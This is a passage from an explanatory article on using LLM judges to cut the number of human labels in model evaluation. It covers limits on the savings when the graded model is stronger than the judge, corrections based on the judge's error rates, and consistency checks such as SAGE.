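The judge adds little precision. The 200 human labels alone would have given an interval of plus or minus 6.3 points, and adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrowed this only to 6.0. A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate less with people's, which narrows the interval to 5.6 points. Without a judge, that would take about 256 human labels.

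With plenty of judge verdicts, the refined method has a simple rule of thumb:

share of human labels saved = (correlation between judge and people)²

In the example, the correlation is 0.47, so the judge saves about 22% of the labels. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half, and one of 0.9 would save 81%. To measure this model's score to within 2 points, the developer would need about 2,000 human labels without the judge and about 1,500 with it. The 100 items may be enough to decide whether a judge can stand in for a rater, but they are far too few to separate two models whose scores are 2 points apart.

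*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends planning a study this way from the start. The researcher aims to estimate people's ratings, uses the judge's ratings as cheap additional data, and decides how many of each to collect based on how well the judge predicts people's ratings.

### Why a judge can save at most half the labels on a stronger model

Correction matters most when the candidate model is better than the judge, because an uncorrected judge can then rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks candidates by its own answers. One candidate gets those 80 right and five more, so it differs from the judge on five questions and the judge gives it 95. A better candidate gets the same 80 right and ten more, and the judge gives it 90. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt,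 2025) proves that the order always reverses when every candidate is right wherever the judge is right.

This is also the situation in which correction helps least. Their main theorem concerns outputs that are either right or wrong. If the judge's verdicts are correct on at least 50% of the candidate's outputs, but on no larger a share than the candidate gets right, then no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

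The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased method that uses only the scores can beat the refined correction described above, so the saving cannot exceed the squared correlation. The second shows that the squared correlation is at most one half under the theorem's condition.

Counting mistakes shows why. Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives a wrong verdict on at least 10 of the 100. If the judge catches 6 of the 10 wrong answers, it misses 4, so at least 6 of its errors must be good answers that it failed. The same holds for any number it catches. At least half of the answers it fails are really right, and a failing verdict is then weak evidence of a mistake. In symbols, let *P* be the share of failed answers that are really wrong, *R* the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, *f* the share of all answers that are wrong, and *g* the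 share that the judge fails. Then:

squared correlation = (P − f) / (1 − f) × (R − g) / (1 − g)

When the judge is better than random, the first fraction is at most *P*, which is itself at most one half, and the second is at most 1, so their product is at most one half. (The 50% accuracy requirement excludes a judge that is informative because it is reliably wrong.) In the example with 6 caught and 6 wrongly failed, the product is 0.24, so the judge saves only about a quarter of the labels even though it judges 90% of the answers correctly.

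Savings in practice were usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to judge other models' answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Adding a judge's verdicts less than doubled the effective number of human labels in every case except when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the verdicts also less than doubled the effective number of labels for all six models graded. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts helped somewhat, but never more than doubled that number when the graded model was stronger than the judge.

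The theorem leaves several ways to do better:

- A judge that is clearly more accurate than the candidate can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises from two to four times the labels.
- Judging may be much easier than answering, for instance when the judge has a correct reference answer. Its verdicts can then be more accurate than the candidate's answers even if the candidate is the stronger model.
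- The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Choosing more carefully which outputs to label could save more, although Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a factor above two when they sampled separately from groups of similar questions.
- It covers only unbiased methods, so one that accepts a small bias can fall outside it.

The limit applies to any cheaper substitute for the labels a study needs, including ratings from other people. On SummEval, for example, crowdworkers' ratings barely correlated with experts' ratings, so using them would save the experts almost no work.

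### Limits on the judge's error rates

Another way to correct a score starts from the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates from labelled outputs how often the judge passes good ones (its sensitivity) and how often it fails bad ones (its specificity), then works back to the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

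In the table of 200 labels, the sensitivity is 134/142 = 0.94 and the specificity is 26/58 = 0.45. The formula gives (0.80 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.45 − 1), or about 0.63 using unrounded rates, compared with 0.68 from the first method. Both estimates depend on the same few labels. Because the denominator is only 0.39, any error in the numerator becomes about 2.5 times as large in the estimate.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this noise by ruling out implausible error rates. They use the human labels to estimate a likely range for each rate. In the example, the judge caught 26 of 58 bad outputs, so the true share it catches is probably between about 38% and 52%. The method then keeps the judge's error rates within those ranges and looks for the combination of failure rate and error rates that best explains the human labels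 and judge verdicts together.

This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, on tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers. When the researchers also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group, the reduction reached about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. Because squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels.

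The limits introduce a small bias, which can persist as the data grows if the limits are wrong. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge flags good outputs matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-point error in that rate distorts the result 19 times as much as a one-point error in the share of failures caught. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only fixed error rates, but the ranges they use in practice come from the same labels as the estimate.

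A developer can also save labels by sending only the difficult cases to people. *Trust or Escalate* estimates a judge's confidence in each comparison and accepts the verdict only if that confidence is above a threshold, which is set so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chooses. This suits tasks where each verdict matters separately. Dorner and colleagues point out that it is riskier for comparing models. A judge may be confident more often about one model's outputs than another's, and leaving out the uncertain cases then skews the comparison.

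### Checking a judge without human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, try to assess judges without any human labels. Their test, SAGE, has a judge compare every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders, for 650 questions. It measures how often a verdict changes when the answers swap places, and how many verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking. If a judge's preferences are circular, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, but the test can't show which. The test takes 19,500 judgements and costs less than $7. Feng and colleagues estimate that human labels on that scale would cost about $82,000.

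Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different strength, and on 25% when all six came from the same model. Even at 25%, it was the most consistent of the 13 judges. Judges were more consistent when they wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, which suggests that they otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

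A consistency check like SAGE can miss errors because a judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score, since length gives the same ranking in either order. Contradictions therefore put a minimum on the number of errors, but no maximum. SAGE swaps the answers, so it would detect the position bias of a judge like Qwen 3 8B, but it cannot detect a preference for formatting, a gap in knowledge or priorities that people do not share.

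Feng and colleagues reply with evidence that more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlated with the error rate at 0.80 on one labelled benchmark and 0.89 on another. But the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation is weaker evidence for choosing between two judges of similar strength. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both sets of answers, but few developers would conclude from this that it is the better judge.

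They also argue that people are a poor standard, because human verdicts changed on 33% of the harder pairs when the order was swapped. However, different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between raters as well as any inconsistency within one person. It does not show that a judge with a lower figure is closer to what people want. The test can still rule out an erratic judge for a few dollars, before anyone pays for the human labels needed to check the remaining judges.
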